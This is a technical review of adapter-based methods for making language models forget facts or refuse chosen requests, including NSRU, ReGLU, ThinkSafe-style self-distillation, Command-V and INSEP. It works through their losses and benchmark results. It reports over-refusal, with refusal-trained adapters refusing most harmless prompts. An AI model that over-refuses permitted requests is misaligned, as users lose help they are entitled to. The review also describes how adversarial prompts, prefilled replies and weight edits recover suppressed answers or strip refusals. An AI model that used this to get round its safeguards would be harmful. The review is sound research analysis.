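On TOFU with Mistral-7B, LUNE stopped the target output on 89.0% of the questions and kept 94.4% of general performance. In the LUNE paper's own run of LoKU, the scores were 85.0% and 92.4%. LUNE withheld the target on 80.8% of reworded questions, so nearly one in five still brought it out. Results improved up to about adapter rank 16 and then levelled off. The paper also reports, as a success, that an attack meant to detect whether an item had been in the training data was right only 18.0% of the time. But if half the test items came from the training data, guessing would be right half the time, and an attacker could reach 82% by reversing every verdict.

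The success rate depended heavily on how the false answers were worded. On a benchmark of real-world facts, it was 88.5% for clear contradictions, 78.0% for hedged statements and 65.3% for loosely related remarks. Liu and colleagues removed expressions of uncertainty such as "I am not sure" from their training answers, so these figures do not show how well a plain refusal would work.

LUNE's use of false statements as targets is the main difficulty for an operator who wants to withhold facts. "The capital of France is not Paris" contains the fact it denies, and a user could guess that. Giving a false employer for a private person may replace the old problem with a new one. Training on refusals instead would turn LUNE into plain refusal training on an adapter.

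The scores for JensUn++, BLADE and LUNE are not comparable because the tests measure different things. Peleg and colleagues count a fact as revealed if even one phrasing succeeds, while Liu and colleagues report the share of individual questions that fail. JensUn++ has the best evidence for clean refusals, but it apparently wasn't tested with an adapter. BLADE and LUNE keep the original weights available, but neither trains the model to refuse.

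## Refusing chosen questions while protecting other answers: NSRU

NSRU (Null-Space Constrained Response-Specified Unlearning) trains a low-rank adapter to refuse a list of questions and suppress the old answers to them. In *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning*, Ju, Wang and colleagues (2026) also limit which inputs the adapter can respond to, so that it has little effect on other questions. The original weights don't change, so unloading the adapter restores the frozen model exactly, which is not the case with LoKU.

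### A question, an old answer and a new reply

Each item in NSRU's forget set contains a question x, the answer y⁻ that the model should stop giving, and the reply y⁺ that it should give instead. In one example from TOFU, the question is about the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father, and the old answer is "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a civil engineer." The new reply begins by identifying the question as a request for personal family information, which the model should not disclose. Ju and colleagues call this opening a grounding prefix. The rest of the reply is a polite refusal and an offer to discuss literary themes or other general subjects.

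A separate language model writes these replies before training begins, and they stay fixed afterwards, so an operator can read and correct them first. The retain set holds ordinary questions with their usual answers.

### The three-part loss

Let ℓ(y | x) be the average negative log probability per token of a reply y to a question x, so that a lower value means a more likely reply. For one forget question and one retained pair (x_r, y_r), the loss is

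L = ℓ(y⁺ | x) − λ_f ℓ(y⁻ | x) + λ_r ℓ(y_r | x_r)

The first term is ordinary training on the refusal, and the third is the same on the retained answer. The second term has a minus sign, which makes it gradient ascent on the old answer. Ju and colleagues set λ_f to 1 and λ_r to 0.5 on TOFU, and used 5 and 3 on WMDP.

Suppose ℓ starts at 2.0 for the refusal, 0.1 for the old answer and 0.2 for the retained answer. With the TOFU weights, the loss is 2.0 − 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.0. If training brings the refusal to 0.5 and the old answer to 6, while the retained answer stays at 0.2, the loss falls to −5.4 and each token of the old answer has a typical probability of about one in 400. The old-answer term continues to lower that probability, as plain gradient ascent would, whereas a capped margin would stop. NSRU relies on the retention term, the projection and a fixed number of training steps to limit the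 damage.

### Finding the directions that retained questions use

Each weight matrix that gets an adapter receives an input vector h, which in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Similar questions tend to produce vectors that lie mostly along a limited number of directions. At each matrix, NSRU estimates these directions for the retained questions and keeps the adapter from acting along them.

NSRU first runs the frozen model on the retained examples and records one input vector from each, at the last token of the question on TOFU and the last token of the text on WMDP. A singular value decomposition of these vectors gives at most 128 perpendicular directions, ordered by energy, which is the total squared length of the vectors along each direction. NSRU protects the fewest directions that together hold at least 90% of the energy in the computed directions.

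The 90% figure excludes any energy beyond the 128th direction, so NSRU may protect less than 90% of the total energy. The 128-direction cap also means that NSRU protects at most about 3% of the directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions.

### The projection

If the protected directions are the columns of a matrix U, the projector

P⊥ = I − UUᵀ

removes the part of a vector that lies along them and keeps the rest. The adapted layer then computes

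W₀h + (α/r)BA(P⊥h)

The frozen matrix W₀ still receives the whole input, but the adapter receives only what remains after the projection.

Suppose retained questions produce two-dimensional inputs along the horizontal axis, such as (5, 0). The protected direction is (1, 0), and P⊥ sets the first coordinate to zero, so a forget question's input of (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Suppose also that the adapter has rank 1, with A = (0.5, 0.5) and B = (1, −1)ᵀ, and that the scaling constant is ignored. Without the projection, the adapter adds (2.5, −2.5) to the layer's output for the retained question and (3.5, −3.5) for the forget question. With the projection, it adds nothing for the retained question and (2, −2) for the forget question.

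Real inputs are less tidy. Another retained question might have the input (4, 1), which the projection reduces to (0, 1), so the adapter adds (0.5, −0.5). The forget question might also lie closer to the retained ones, say at (5, 0.5). The projection would then leave only (0, 0.5), and the adapter would have to be eight times as strong to add (2, −2). At that strength it would add (4, −4) for the retained question at (4, 1), twice the change it makes to the forget question. So the projection helps most when the model represents the two kinds of question very differently. On TOFU, where all the questions concern invented writers and share a format, the representations probably overlap a good deal.

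P⊥ is part of the adapter during training, so it constrains every update, whichever optimiser the developer uses. *Orthogonal Subspace Projection for Continual Machine Unlearning via SVD-Based LoRA* (2026) warns that the simpler method of training an ordinary adapter and projecting it afterwards often moves the weights to a worse point and can severely weaken the suppression. After NSRU training, the operator can multiply A by P⊥ and store the result as an ordinary adapter of the same rank.

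### When the protection is exact

Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections*, prove that such a projection can leave a model's output on an example completely unchanged, however large the update. Every input vector the example produces must lie in the protected subspace at every layer, and training must change only the projected matrices. Their method, COP, protects earlier suppressions from later ones, but the same mathematics applies here. They add that protection is only approximate in practice, because the estimated subspace leaves out some directions and a paraphrase of a protected example may fall partly outside it.

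NSRU is far from meeting these conditions. It records one token from each retained example, but its adapters act on every token of the question and answer. Even if the last token of a retained question lies entirely inside the protected subspace, the adapters can still change how the model processes earlier tokens, which affect the last token through attention. Ju and colleagues therefore guarantee only that, to a first approximation, the adapter has a small effect on inputs close to the protected subspace.

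### Results on TOFU and WMDP

For TOFU, Ju and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They attached rank-64 adapters to all four attention projections (query, key, value and output) in the last 16 layers, the upper half of the model, and trained for 300 steps with an effective batch size of 32. The evaluation follows *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a shared framework for testing suppression methods. They also used ROUGE to measure how closely the wording of the model's reply matches the refusal target, a measure they added themselves. The results below are for the 5% forget set. TRU is an earlier method that also trains towards written refusals.

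| Model | Extraction strength | Retain ROUGE | Model utility | Overlap with refusal target | Forget quality (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9569 | 0.9798 | 0.6256 | 0.0735 | 6.5 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0291 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ |
| NPO | 0.0360 | 0.2314 | 0.0960 | 0.0923 | 0.0878 |
| TRU | 0.0000 | 0.4651 | 0.4845 | 0.3501 | 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹⁷ |
| NSRU | 0.0000 | 0.9626 | 0.6863 | 0.4821 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ |

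NSRU reduces extraction strength to zero while leaving the retained answers almost unchanged. Low extraction strength alone is easy to achieve, since gradient ascent nearly does so by ruining the model. On the 10% set, NSRU's extraction strength was again zero and its retain ROUGE was 0.9640, but overlap with the refusal target fell to 0.3642, about the same as TRU's.

NSRU's utility score is 0.06 higher than the original model's score of 0.6256. Only preserving the original model's behaviour would not raise the score, so NSRU must also have changed that behaviour in some way, which Ju and colleagues do not explain.

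The ROUGE score of 0.48 measures how much the wording of the replies overlaps with the target, so it doesn't mean that the model refused about half the time. A sensible refusal in different words would score low, and a garbled copy of the target could score fairly high. An operator would also want to know how many replies were clear refusals.

For WMDP, Ju and colleagues trained adapters on Zephyr-7B. Accuracy on the biology questions fell from 63.6% to 27.3%, while MMLU accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.5%. On the cybersecurity questions, accuracy fell from 44.7% to 27.7%, with MMLU at 57.5%. Accuracy on MMLU questions related to cybersecurity fell slightly more than overall MMLU accuracy, from 55.3% to 52.3%. With roughly 2,000 cybersecurity questions, 27.7% is still clearly above chance, probably because of a little remaining knowledge or some skew in the answer letters.

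The comparison with other methods looks too favourable to NSRU. In these experiments RMU, the suppression method associated with WMDP, reduced Zephyr-7B's MMLU accuracy to 23%, no better than guessing. But when Li and colleagues applied RMU's forerunner, CUT, to the same model, it scored 29.3% on biology and still scored 57.0% on MMLU, which is close to NSRU's result. Ju and colleagues took the baselines' settings from the original papers or from OpenUnlearning, and at least some evidently did not suit this experiment.

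### Learning to refuse without suppressing the answer

Ju and colleagues also removed one part of the method at a time and repeated the 5% TOFU test.

| Version | Extraction strength | Retain ROUGE | Model utility | Overlap with refusal target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full NSRU | 0.0000 | 0.9626 | 0.6863 | 0.4821 |
| No term against the old answer | 0.8304 | 0.9798 | 0.6271 | 0.8719 |
| No training on the refusal | 0.0000 | 0.9155 | 0.6032 | 0.0000 |
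| No grounding prefix | 0.0000 | 0.8635 | 0.6356 | 0.0083 |
| No retention term | 0.0000 | 0.2965 | 0.0000 | 0.3543 |
| No projection | 0.0000 | 0.9016 | 0.6123 | 0.3560 |

The second row matters most for anyone who plans to train an adapter on refusals alone. The outputs of that version matched the refusals far more closely than those of full NSRU, with an overlap of 0.8719. A user asking about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father would very likely have received a polite refusal. But extraction strength fell only from 0.9569 before training to 0.8304.

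This is possible because a model produces an answer one token at a time, and a refusal differs from the old answer from the first token. Suppose the original model begins its answer with "The" with a probability of 0.95, and later, after "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a", also gives "civil" a probability of 0.95. Training on the refusal lowers the probability of the opening "The" to perhaps 0.001. The whole answer becomes about 950 times less likely, entirely because of the first token. None of the refusal examples contains the words "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a", so training doesn't directly target what follows them. If those words do appear in the reply, "civil engineer" is still the likely continuation.

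Extraction strength tests for this. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (2026) defines the score as 1 − k/T, where T is the number of tokens in the answer and k is how many of the first tokens the experimenter has to supply before the model predicts all the others correctly. Counting words as tokens, the answer about the father has nine, so a model that needs only "The" scores 8/9, or 0.89. The refusing model's average of 0.83 means that it typically needed about the first sixth of an answer, while the original needed about the first 4%. Refusal training therefore had only a small effect beyond the first token.

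The term against the old answer closes this gap because it lowers the probability of each token of that answer given the true tokens before it. For example, it makes "civil" less likely after "The father of Hsiao Yun-Hwa is a", whether or not the model would have generated those words itself. JensUn++ addresses the same weakness by training the model to switch to a refusal partway through an answer.

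This also means that the score of zero was measured on the same text, in the same contexts, that the suppression term trained on. Extraction strength is also a brittle measure, because it requires an exact match through to the end. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) points out that a model that gets nearly the whole answer right but gets a name wrong near the end can score the same as one that fails to match from the first word.

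A score of exactly zero is also odd because a model scores above zero on a question if it can predict just the last token when given all the others. In this example the last token is a full stop, and any competent model would expect one after "is a civil engineer", even if it had never heard of Hsiao Yun-Hwa. If the score counts closing punctuation, zero across 200 questions means that NSRU has disrupted even this prediction. Forgetting would not cause that much disruption, but gradient ascent without a cap probably would.

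### Refusals weaken as suppression grows

Adding the term against the old answer cut the overlap with the refusal target from 0.8719 to 0.4821. When Ju and colleagues raised the term's weight, λ_f, the overlap fell from 0.77 to 0.45, but extraction strength was zero at every value they tried. By that measure, the lowest weight removed as much of the old answer as the highest, and its refusals were much closer to the target. An operator who cares about the wording of the refusal would do better with a smaller weight than the one used for the main results. Raising the retention weight increased retain ROUGE from 0.86 to 0.98 but also reduced the overlap from 0.52 to 0.38.

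Removing the grounding prefix had a surprisingly large effect. That version still trained on the polite refusal itself, but its overlap with the target was 0.0083, lower than the original model's. Ju and colleagues take this as evidence that the model needs explicit training on a safe reply. That explains why the version with no refusal training failed, but this version had such training and still failed. With the prefix, the longer target may have given the refusal enough weight against gradient ascent, or the shared opening may have made the refusals easier to learn. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

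The projection helps. Without it, retain ROUGE fell from 0.9626 to 0.9016 and utility from 0.6863 to 0.6123. But the retention term matters far more. When Ju and colleagues removed that term and kept the projection, retain ROUGE fell to 0.2965 and utility to zero. The projection alone did not protect the other answers, which fits the gaps in its coverage.

Raising the rank from 8 to 128 barely changed retained performance and slightly improved the refusals. Adapting only the value projections reduced extraction strength to zero, but adapting all four projections gave clearly better refusals.

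### NSRU does not resemble a model that never learned the facts

TOFU measures forget quality as the p-value of a test comparing the unlearned model with one that never saw the forgotten writers. On the 5% set, NSRU's p-value was 1.39 × 10⁻⁶, far below the usual threshold of 0.05, so the test easily distinguishes the two models. NPO's was 0.0878, too high for the test to distinguish them at that threshold.

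With 200 questions on each side, one can turn these p-values back into the gap that the test measures, which runs from 0 when two distributions are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. The gap is about 0.38 for the original model, 0.27 for NSRU and 0.13 for NPO. NSRU has moved some of the way towards the comparison model. Gradient ascent's p-value of 1.94 × 10⁻¹¹⁹ is the lowest that 200 questions allow and corresponds to a gap of 1. (The same figure appears for the 10% set, where 400 questions would allow a value near 10⁻²³⁹, so that comparison may have used only half of them.)

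Without the projection, NSRU's p-value was 7.8 × 10⁻¹¹⁷, which corresponds to a gap of almost 1. The original model has learned all the answers, yet its gap is only 0.38. The version without the projection has therefore almost certainly overshot, rating the true answers as less plausible than a model that never learned them would. The projection limited this overshoot. Without the term against the old answer, the p-value was 3.1 × 10⁻¹², close to the original model's.

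Ju and colleagues argue that forget quality cannot be the only criterion, since NPO had the best forget quality but a utility of just 0.096. Their argument is right for an adapter meant only to refuse, but their results can't support a claim of erasure.

### Changed formats, languages and adversarial prompts

Ju and colleagues then rewrote the TOFU questions in other formats, such as filling in a blank or picking the odd one out. NSRU gave the forgotten words near-zero probability in the blanks, and it did better on retained material than every other suppressed model in all three reported formats. They give no scores for the original model on these tests, so it is unclear how much performance on retained material fell.

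Translating the WMDP questions into Chinese, Spanish and Russian recovered no knowledge. Separately, placing the questions inside three standard kinds of adversarial prompt raised accuracy to at most 26.6% on biology and 29.5% on cybersecurity. The cybersecurity figure is more than four percentage points above chance, so some knowledge did return, though little compared with the original 44.7%.

These tests are mild. The adversarial wordings were fixed in advance rather than adapted to the model. The score still came from the four answer letters, so the experiment provides little evidence of what the model would write in prose. The second row of the ablation suggests starting the model's reply for it as a more targeted check. OpenUnlearning includes such a test, in which the reply begins with a phrase of agreement, but Ju and colleagues do not report it.

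The NSRU paper tests robustness only with prompts. It cites work showing that further fine-tuning can undo suppression, but does not test NSRU against relearning or quantisation. The projection offers no obvious protection against relearning, since further training need not keep to the same directions.

### Other ways of confining an adapter

ReGLU, the method of Xiao and colleagues, also uses directions computed from retained examples, but it constrains the adapter's output. It takes the 128 strongest directions, P_B, in a frozen matrix's outputs for retained examples, and adds a penalty, ‖BᵀP_B‖², that discourages the adapter from writing along them. This constraint is weaker than NSRU's. Training can accept some penalty in order to lower other terms of the loss, and the adapter may still respond to a retained question at full strength as long as the change lies outside those directions.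 That change may still affect later layers.

ReGLU also chooses the adapter's initial weights. It finds output directions in which the forget examples have high energy and the retained examples low energy, then builds the initial A and B from the frozen matrix along those directions. With only the basic loss of gradient ascent plus a retention term, average accuracy on WMDP was 47.7%. Adding the penalty alone reduced it to 40.4%, the new initialization alone to 39.9%, and both together to 35.1%. However, the initialization moves part of the original matrix into the adapter, as LoKU's does, so unloading a ReGLU adapter leaves altered weights unless the operator restores them from a saved copy.

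To check that the penalty works, Xiao and colleagues report an orthogonality score of 0.87 for ReGLU, 0.82 without the penalty and 0.70 for LoKU's starting point. They define the score as 1 minus the average squared cosine between the adapter's output directions and the protected ones. But with 128 perpendicular protected directions, that average cannot exceed 1/128, so the score could never be below 0.99. They probably summed the squared cosines over the protected directions for each output direction instead. If so, the penalty reduces the share of the output directions' squared length that lies in the protected subspace from 18% to 13%, compared with about 3% for a random direction in 4,096 dimensions.

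Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, put the constraint on the input side, as NSRU does, but they don't train the model to refuse. Their low-rank method, UUE-L, adds adapters after the feed-forward part of some middle layers. For each forget example, they first find the small change to the layer's output that would make the old answer more likely. They then train the adapter to push the output towards the opposite of that altered vector. The update can use only directions in which the retained examples have energy below a threshold γ, so the total change to the retained vectors is at most √γ times the size of the update. They also note that if the forget examples have no component in the permitted directions, no update can affect them.

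They deliberately avoid training towards a refusal, because they think it may hide the answer without removing the underlying knowledge. NSRU's ablation supports this for refusal training alone. But their alternative, reversing the whole vector, disturbs more than the targeted fact. When asked where one invented writer was born, a model suppressed by their full-rank version replied "I can't reliably the birthplace." Other replies broke off in the middle of a name.

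All three papers tested Zephyr-7B on WMDP:

| Method | Adapter's constraint | Trains a refusal | Biology accuracy | Cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSRU | Protected directions removed from its input | Yes | 63.6% to 27.3% | 44.7% to 27.7% | 57.7% to 56.5% (biology) or 57.5% (cybersecurity) |
| ReGLU | Penalty on protected directions in its output | No | 64.7% to 41.8% | 44.5% to 28.4% | At least 95% of original |
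| UUE-L | Only low-energy input directions allowed | No | 64.5% to 35.8% | 44.5% to 33.1% | 60.8% to 49.3% |

NSRU has the best figures, though the rows are not strictly comparable. Wang and colleagues report MMLU mainly on subjects close to the hazardous ones, where damage is more likely, and they appear to have suppressed both fields in a single model. Baselines also vary widely between papers. For example, RMU's biology accuracy on this model is 24.7% in the NSRU experiments and 40.9% in those by Wang and colleagues.

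Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, criticises NSRU's choice of retained examples. He argues that directions estimated from general text may protect trivia and everyday coding but not the legitimate questions closest to the forbidden ones, such as how to check a security patch. He uses the same input-side projection but estimates the protected directions from harmless questions, each paired with a hazardous one. In his measurements, 10 of these harmless questions occupied 4% of the dimensions on average and 500 occupied 27%, so a cap of 128 directions might well miss some of them.

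His adapter made Qwen3.5-4B comply with 3.9% of hazardous requests, down from 22.5%, without any training on refusals. It seems to have strengthened the model's existing tendency to refuse, because SmolLM3-3B, which almost never refused beforehand, did not start refusing. Qwen's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%, so it refused more often but could still identify the right answers about as well as before. NSRU lowered accuracy on these questions much further, though on a different model, perhaps because it adapts more matrices in more layers. Ju and colleagues did not measure how often their model complied with hazardous requests.

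We don't yet know whether the closer-matched projection protects harmless questions better. Ronchetti measured this by how often the model answered them instead of refusing. Qwen answered every one with no adapter, with the projected adapter, and with an ordinary adapter that had no projection, so this measure could not have shown a benefit.

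## Adapters that refuse harmful requests: boundary-aware self-distillation and INSEP

NSRU works from a list of questions, so an operator can check in advance everything the adapter should refuse. But an operator who wants a model to refuse a kind of request, such as help with political manipulation, can't list every form the request might take. The training prompts are only a sample, so the adapter has to learn a boundary that also holds for prompts outside the training set. Harmful requests get through if the boundary is too narrow, but the main drawback is usually over-refusal, which happens when the boundary is too wide.

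### A boundary inside a topic

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, study cases where a model should refuse some prompts on a topic but answer others. A civics tutor and a public-sector assistant might run on the same model, and both should answer factual questions about an election, but their operators may want them to refuse different kinds of campaign writing. In the paper, Ω is the set of all prompts on a topic, and H is the subset the model should refuse. An ideal model refuses with probability 1 inside H and 0 elsewhere. A trained model's refusal probability changes more gradually between similar prompts, so training that raises it inside H can also raise it just outside.

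To measure this, López-Ávila and colleagues built pairs of prompts that share a subject but differ in what the user wants. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in carrying out the 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that the agency's enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many people would call the second request ordinary political opinion. López-Ávila and colleagues accept that the operator chooses this boundary and that there is no objective test for it.

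Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that models over-refuse because refusal training teaches them to react to particular cues in harmful prompts, including cues that are harmless in themselves. For example, if every training prompt that mentions the border force asks for propaganda, a model that refuses whenever the border force comes up would fit the training data perfectly. Only harmless prompts about the agency would reveal the mistake.

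### Refusals in the model's own words

The boundary-aware method builds on *ThinkSafe* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026). Both papers work with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. ThinkSafe adds an instruction before each harmful prompt to tell the model that the prompt is harmful and that it should refuse. The model then writes its reasoning and refusal, and a separate safety classifier rejects any unsafe replies. Training pairs each accepted reply with the original prompt, without the instruction, so the adapter learns to refuse without being told. This is a form of self-distillation because the model learns from its own output.

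Training on the model's own words is meant to change whether it refuses without changing how it writes and reasons. Lee and colleagues measured how predictable the training replies were to the original Qwen3-1.7B. The model's own replies had a perplexity of 1.55, compared with 7.35 for the STAR-1 replies, which came from a larger model.

Training with a fixed refusal template caused much more over-refusal than ThinkSafe did. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts whose wording or subject resembles that of harmful ones. On Qwen3-8B, training with a template raised the refusal rate on XSTest from 0.4% to 37.6%, while ThinkSafe raised it only to 1.2%. The two methods used different training data, so the template may not account for the whole difference. ThinkSafe also reduced the average rate of harmful replies on three general benchmarks from 26.0% to 5.6%. It relies on the original model being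 able to recognise a harmful request, which a model with no safety training might not do.

The instruction to refuse doesn't always work. When López-Ávila and colleagues tried it once on each of 40,293 political prompts, they got no acceptable refusal for 8,009 of them (19.88%). Dropping these prompts may remove the hardest examples from the training set. Retrying with stronger instructions left only 79 failures. They also tried giving each failed prompt a generic refusal borrowed from another prompt. They don't claim that either method produces a better final model.

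### The frozen model as its own reference

The training loss treats harmful and harmless prompts differently. With p for the adapted model's probabilities and p₀ for the frozen model's, it is

L = (1/N) [ Σ over harmful examples' tokens of −log p(refusal token) + Σ over harmless examples' tokens of KL(p₀ ‖ p) ]

where N is the total number of tokens that contribute. The first part is ordinary training on the refusal. Unlike a margin loss or NSRU, it has no term against the answer that the model would otherwise have given. NSRU's ablation suggests that such an answer may remain easy to recover once a reply has begun to give it, and López-Ávila and colleagues don't report a test for this.

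The second part is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the two models' predictions for the next token:

KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ over tokens v of p₀(v) log[p₀(v)/p(v)]

Suppose the reply to the harmless question about the border force could begin with one of only three words, and that refusal training has made "Sorry" much more likely.

| Next word | Frozen model, p₀ | Adapted model, p | Contribution to KL |
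|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 0.80 | 0.50 | +0.376 |
| "In" | 0.15 | 0.10 | +0.061 |
| "Sorry" | 0.05 | 0.40 | −0.104 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.333 |

The KL term pushes each word's logit by p₀ − p, which is +0.30 for "The", +0.05 for "In" and −0.35 for "Sorry". The pushes fall to zero when the adapted model matches the frozen one again. Cross-entropy on a reply that happened to begin with "The" would instead keep pushing that word's probability toward 1. The KL term therefore preserves the model's original range of answers, including its small chance of refusing.

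Computing this term requires the frozen model's predictions throughout training. With a low-rank adapter, skipping the added product BA gives exactly the frozen layer's output. López-Ávila and colleagues run each harmless example through the network with the adapter off to get p₀, then with it on to get p. They calculate gradients only for the second run.

A separate copy of an eight-billion-parameter model would take about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Switching the adapter off removes the need for this copy but requires an extra forward pass. The calculation still needs a lot of memory, because Qwen3 has a vocabulary of roughly 150,000 tokens and a training example can be 16,384 tokens long, which means about 2.5 billion probabilities per model. The method therefore computes the divergence in blocks of 1,024 tokens. It also requires the base weights to be unchanged, so it would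 get the wrong reference with LoKU's initialization, which changes them.

López-Ávila and colleagues didn't compare the KL term with ordinary training on the same harmless replies, but Lee and colleagues did, and found modest evidence in its favor on one small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The KL version lowered their combined rate of harmful replies and over-refusals from 29.65% to 26.4%, and raised average accuracy on reasoning tests from 43.97% to 45.5%.

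### What the harmless examples change

The main experiments used rank-32 adapters on Qwen3-8B. After four training passes over the refusals alone, with failed prompts retried, the model refused 84.75% of harmful political prompts, up from 9.47%. Unsafe replies on the three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%, even though all the training prompts were about politics. But the model also refused 74% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2%.

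The results below come from longer training (twelve passes) and are averaged over two random seeds. The untrained model has no reported score on the pairs.

| Training data | Harmful political prompts refused | Harmful side of pairs refused | Harmless side of pairs refused | XSTest prompts refused | Unsafe replies, general benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9.5% | – | – | 2.0% | 26.3% |
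| Refusals only | 83.6% | 95.6% | 63.6% | 70.0% | 0.2% |
| Refusals and general harmless prompts | 76.0% | 89.8% | 31.0% | 3.0% | 20.6% |
| Refusals, general harmless prompts and harmless sides of pairs | 74.8% | 87.4% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 19.0% |

The refusals-only model used retried prompts, while the other two used only refusals that succeeded on the first attempt, so the models differ in more than their harmless data. Still, once over-refusal came down, about 20% of replies on the general benchmarks were unsafe again. Most of the apparent improvement on other subjects probably came from refusing almost anything that looked suspicious. ThinkSafe had much better general results, with 5.6% harmful replies at 1.2% over-refusal, because it was trained on harmful prompts about many subjects.

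Training on general harmless prompts nearly eliminated over-refusal on XSTest, but the model still refused 31% of the harmless political questions closest to the boundary. Training on prompts from similar pairs eliminated most of these refusals. In a separate comparison after four passes, adding such prompts reduced refusals of harmless questions from 32.94% to 4.16%, and of harmful ones from 91.88% to 87.72%. Across 1,539 test pairs, the model answered 443 more harmless questions and 64 more harmful ones.

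The source of the harmless replies also mattered. One training set used replies from an outside model, and another used Qwen's own replies to nearly the same prompts. Using Qwen's replies lowered over-refusal on XSTest from 15.2% to 5.2% in one comparison and from 25.2% to 4.4% in another, with a modest rise in unsafe replies. The KL term never trains the model to copy these replies; it only compares the two distributions along their text. Qwen would rarely write the sentences in the outside replies, so comparing the distributions there may protect its usual reasoning less well. But López-Ávila and colleagues also filtered refusals out of Qwen's replies and not the outside ones, so the cause isn't certain.

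They collected another 11,955 harmless prompts that contain dangerous-looking words, such as "morphine" in the context of academic chemistry. Adding these to the refusal data greatly reduced over-refusal on XSTest. The paper reports in one place that the addition reduced unsafe replies and in another that it raised them from near zero. A rise is more plausible because training on refusals alone had left almost no unsafe replies to remove.

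The evidence comes from one topic and mostly from one model. When López-Ávila and colleagues added harmless boundary prompts to the training of a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, over-refusal on the harmless prompts in the pairs fell from 82.0% to 28.7%. Over-refusal also fell for Qwen, to a much lower rate. The same classifier, WildGuard, selected most of the training replies and judged the refusals, so training may have favoured replies that WildGuard misjudges.

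The test prompts also have flaws. One is a question about the consequences of a 2019 military coup in Pakistan, which never happened. A model that invents an answer passes, because the judge checks only whether the model refused.

### Other policies and other models

Different operators may want the same model to refuse different things. Eight policies can be combined in 256 ways, too many to train an adapter for each. *Compliance2LoRA* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) trains a second network that generates the adapter's matrices A and B from descriptions of the chosen policies. On a seven-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the generated adapter raised the share of safe replies from 80.0% to 97.6%. Writing the policies into every prompt gave 93.6%, and training the model on them directly gave 97.0%.

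Turning a policy off had a weaker effect. With an earlier version of the generator, which lacked the last training stage, 90.9% of replies were still safe when the relevant policy was off. That is closer to full refusal than to the original model's rate. Pathmanathan and Huang measured the share of safe replies and how often the model's reasoning mentioned a policy, and neither measure would reveal over-refusal.

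Reusing an adapter on another model is harder because its matrices must match the size of the model's layers. Llama 3.2 3B passes 3,072 numbers between layers, and Llama 3.1 8B passes 4,096. Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Command-V*, avoid the mismatch by using a different kind of adapter, one that edits activations and leaves the weight matrices alone. For an activation vector h, it computes

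h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

In the experiments, W₁ reduced h to 8 numbers and W₂ᵀ expanded the result back to full size, so the edit had rank 8. The adapter applied this edit only at the last token of the prompt, in every other layer.

To move such an adapter from the 3B model to the 8B model, Wang and colleagues ran both on 1,030 general prompts, recorded their activations at corresponding layers, and used least squares to find matrices that convert one model's activations into the other's. When the 8B model runs, it converts an activation into the 3B model's form, computes the adapter's edit there, converts the edit back and adds it to its own activation. Calculating the matrices took seconds and required no further training. The 1,030 prompts span at most 1,030 directions, and the conversion discards any part of an activation outside them.

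Wang and colleagues trained the original adapter to resist jailbreaks and tested it on 2,000 adversarial harmful prompts. Moving the 3B model's adapter to the 8B model reduced attack success from 36.85% to 20.40%. Training an adapter directly on the 8B model reduced it to 21.05% at one checkpoint, but attack success rose to 28.55% by the end of training, so moving the adapter worked about as well as stopping direct training at the right time. Moving the 8B model's adapter to the 3B model reduced attack success from 31.30% to 16.4%, while direct training reduced it to 12.20%.

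Over-refusal increased more with transfer than with direct training. On 221 harmless prompts that resembled jailbreaks, the rates were as follows.

| Model | No adapter | Adapter trained on this model | Adapter moved from the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.36% | 2.26% | 4.52% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.17% | 8.60% | 14.48% |

For the 8B model, the last two rates correspond to only 5 and 10 refusals, so the difference between them may be due to chance. The 3B model refused 19 and 32 prompts. These results do not show whether a LoRA adapter, which changes the weights, would transfer equally well.

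### INSEP: refusals that are harder to remove

Developers can also train adapters to weaken refusal, as Wang and colleagues did on several models. Someone with access to the weights can also remove many refusals by editing the model directly, without retraining. Several such edits rely on a measurable difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), from researchers at J.P. Morgan, shrinks this difference while keeping the refusals. It freezes the base weights and trains rank-32 adapters on the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward parts of the model's layers.

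Their loss has four terms:

L = λ_d(d/d₀) + λ_r R + λ_c C + λ_p P

The first term measures how far apart the two groups of activations are. On the line through the groups' averages, let m_H and m_B be the average positions of harmful and harmless prompts, and v_H and v_B their variances. The separability is

d = (m_H − m_B)² / (v_H + v_B)

and d₀ is its value before training. The model can't reduce d just by shrinking all its activations, because that reduces the top and bottom of the fraction equally. In one layer of Llama-3.2-1B, training narrowed the gap between the averages from 2.13 to 0.09 and widened the typical spread from 0.39 to 1.33. That takes d from about 15 to about 0.002. At each step, INSEP draws 128 prompts of each kind and trains on the 64 harmful and 64 harmless ones that are easiest to tell apart.

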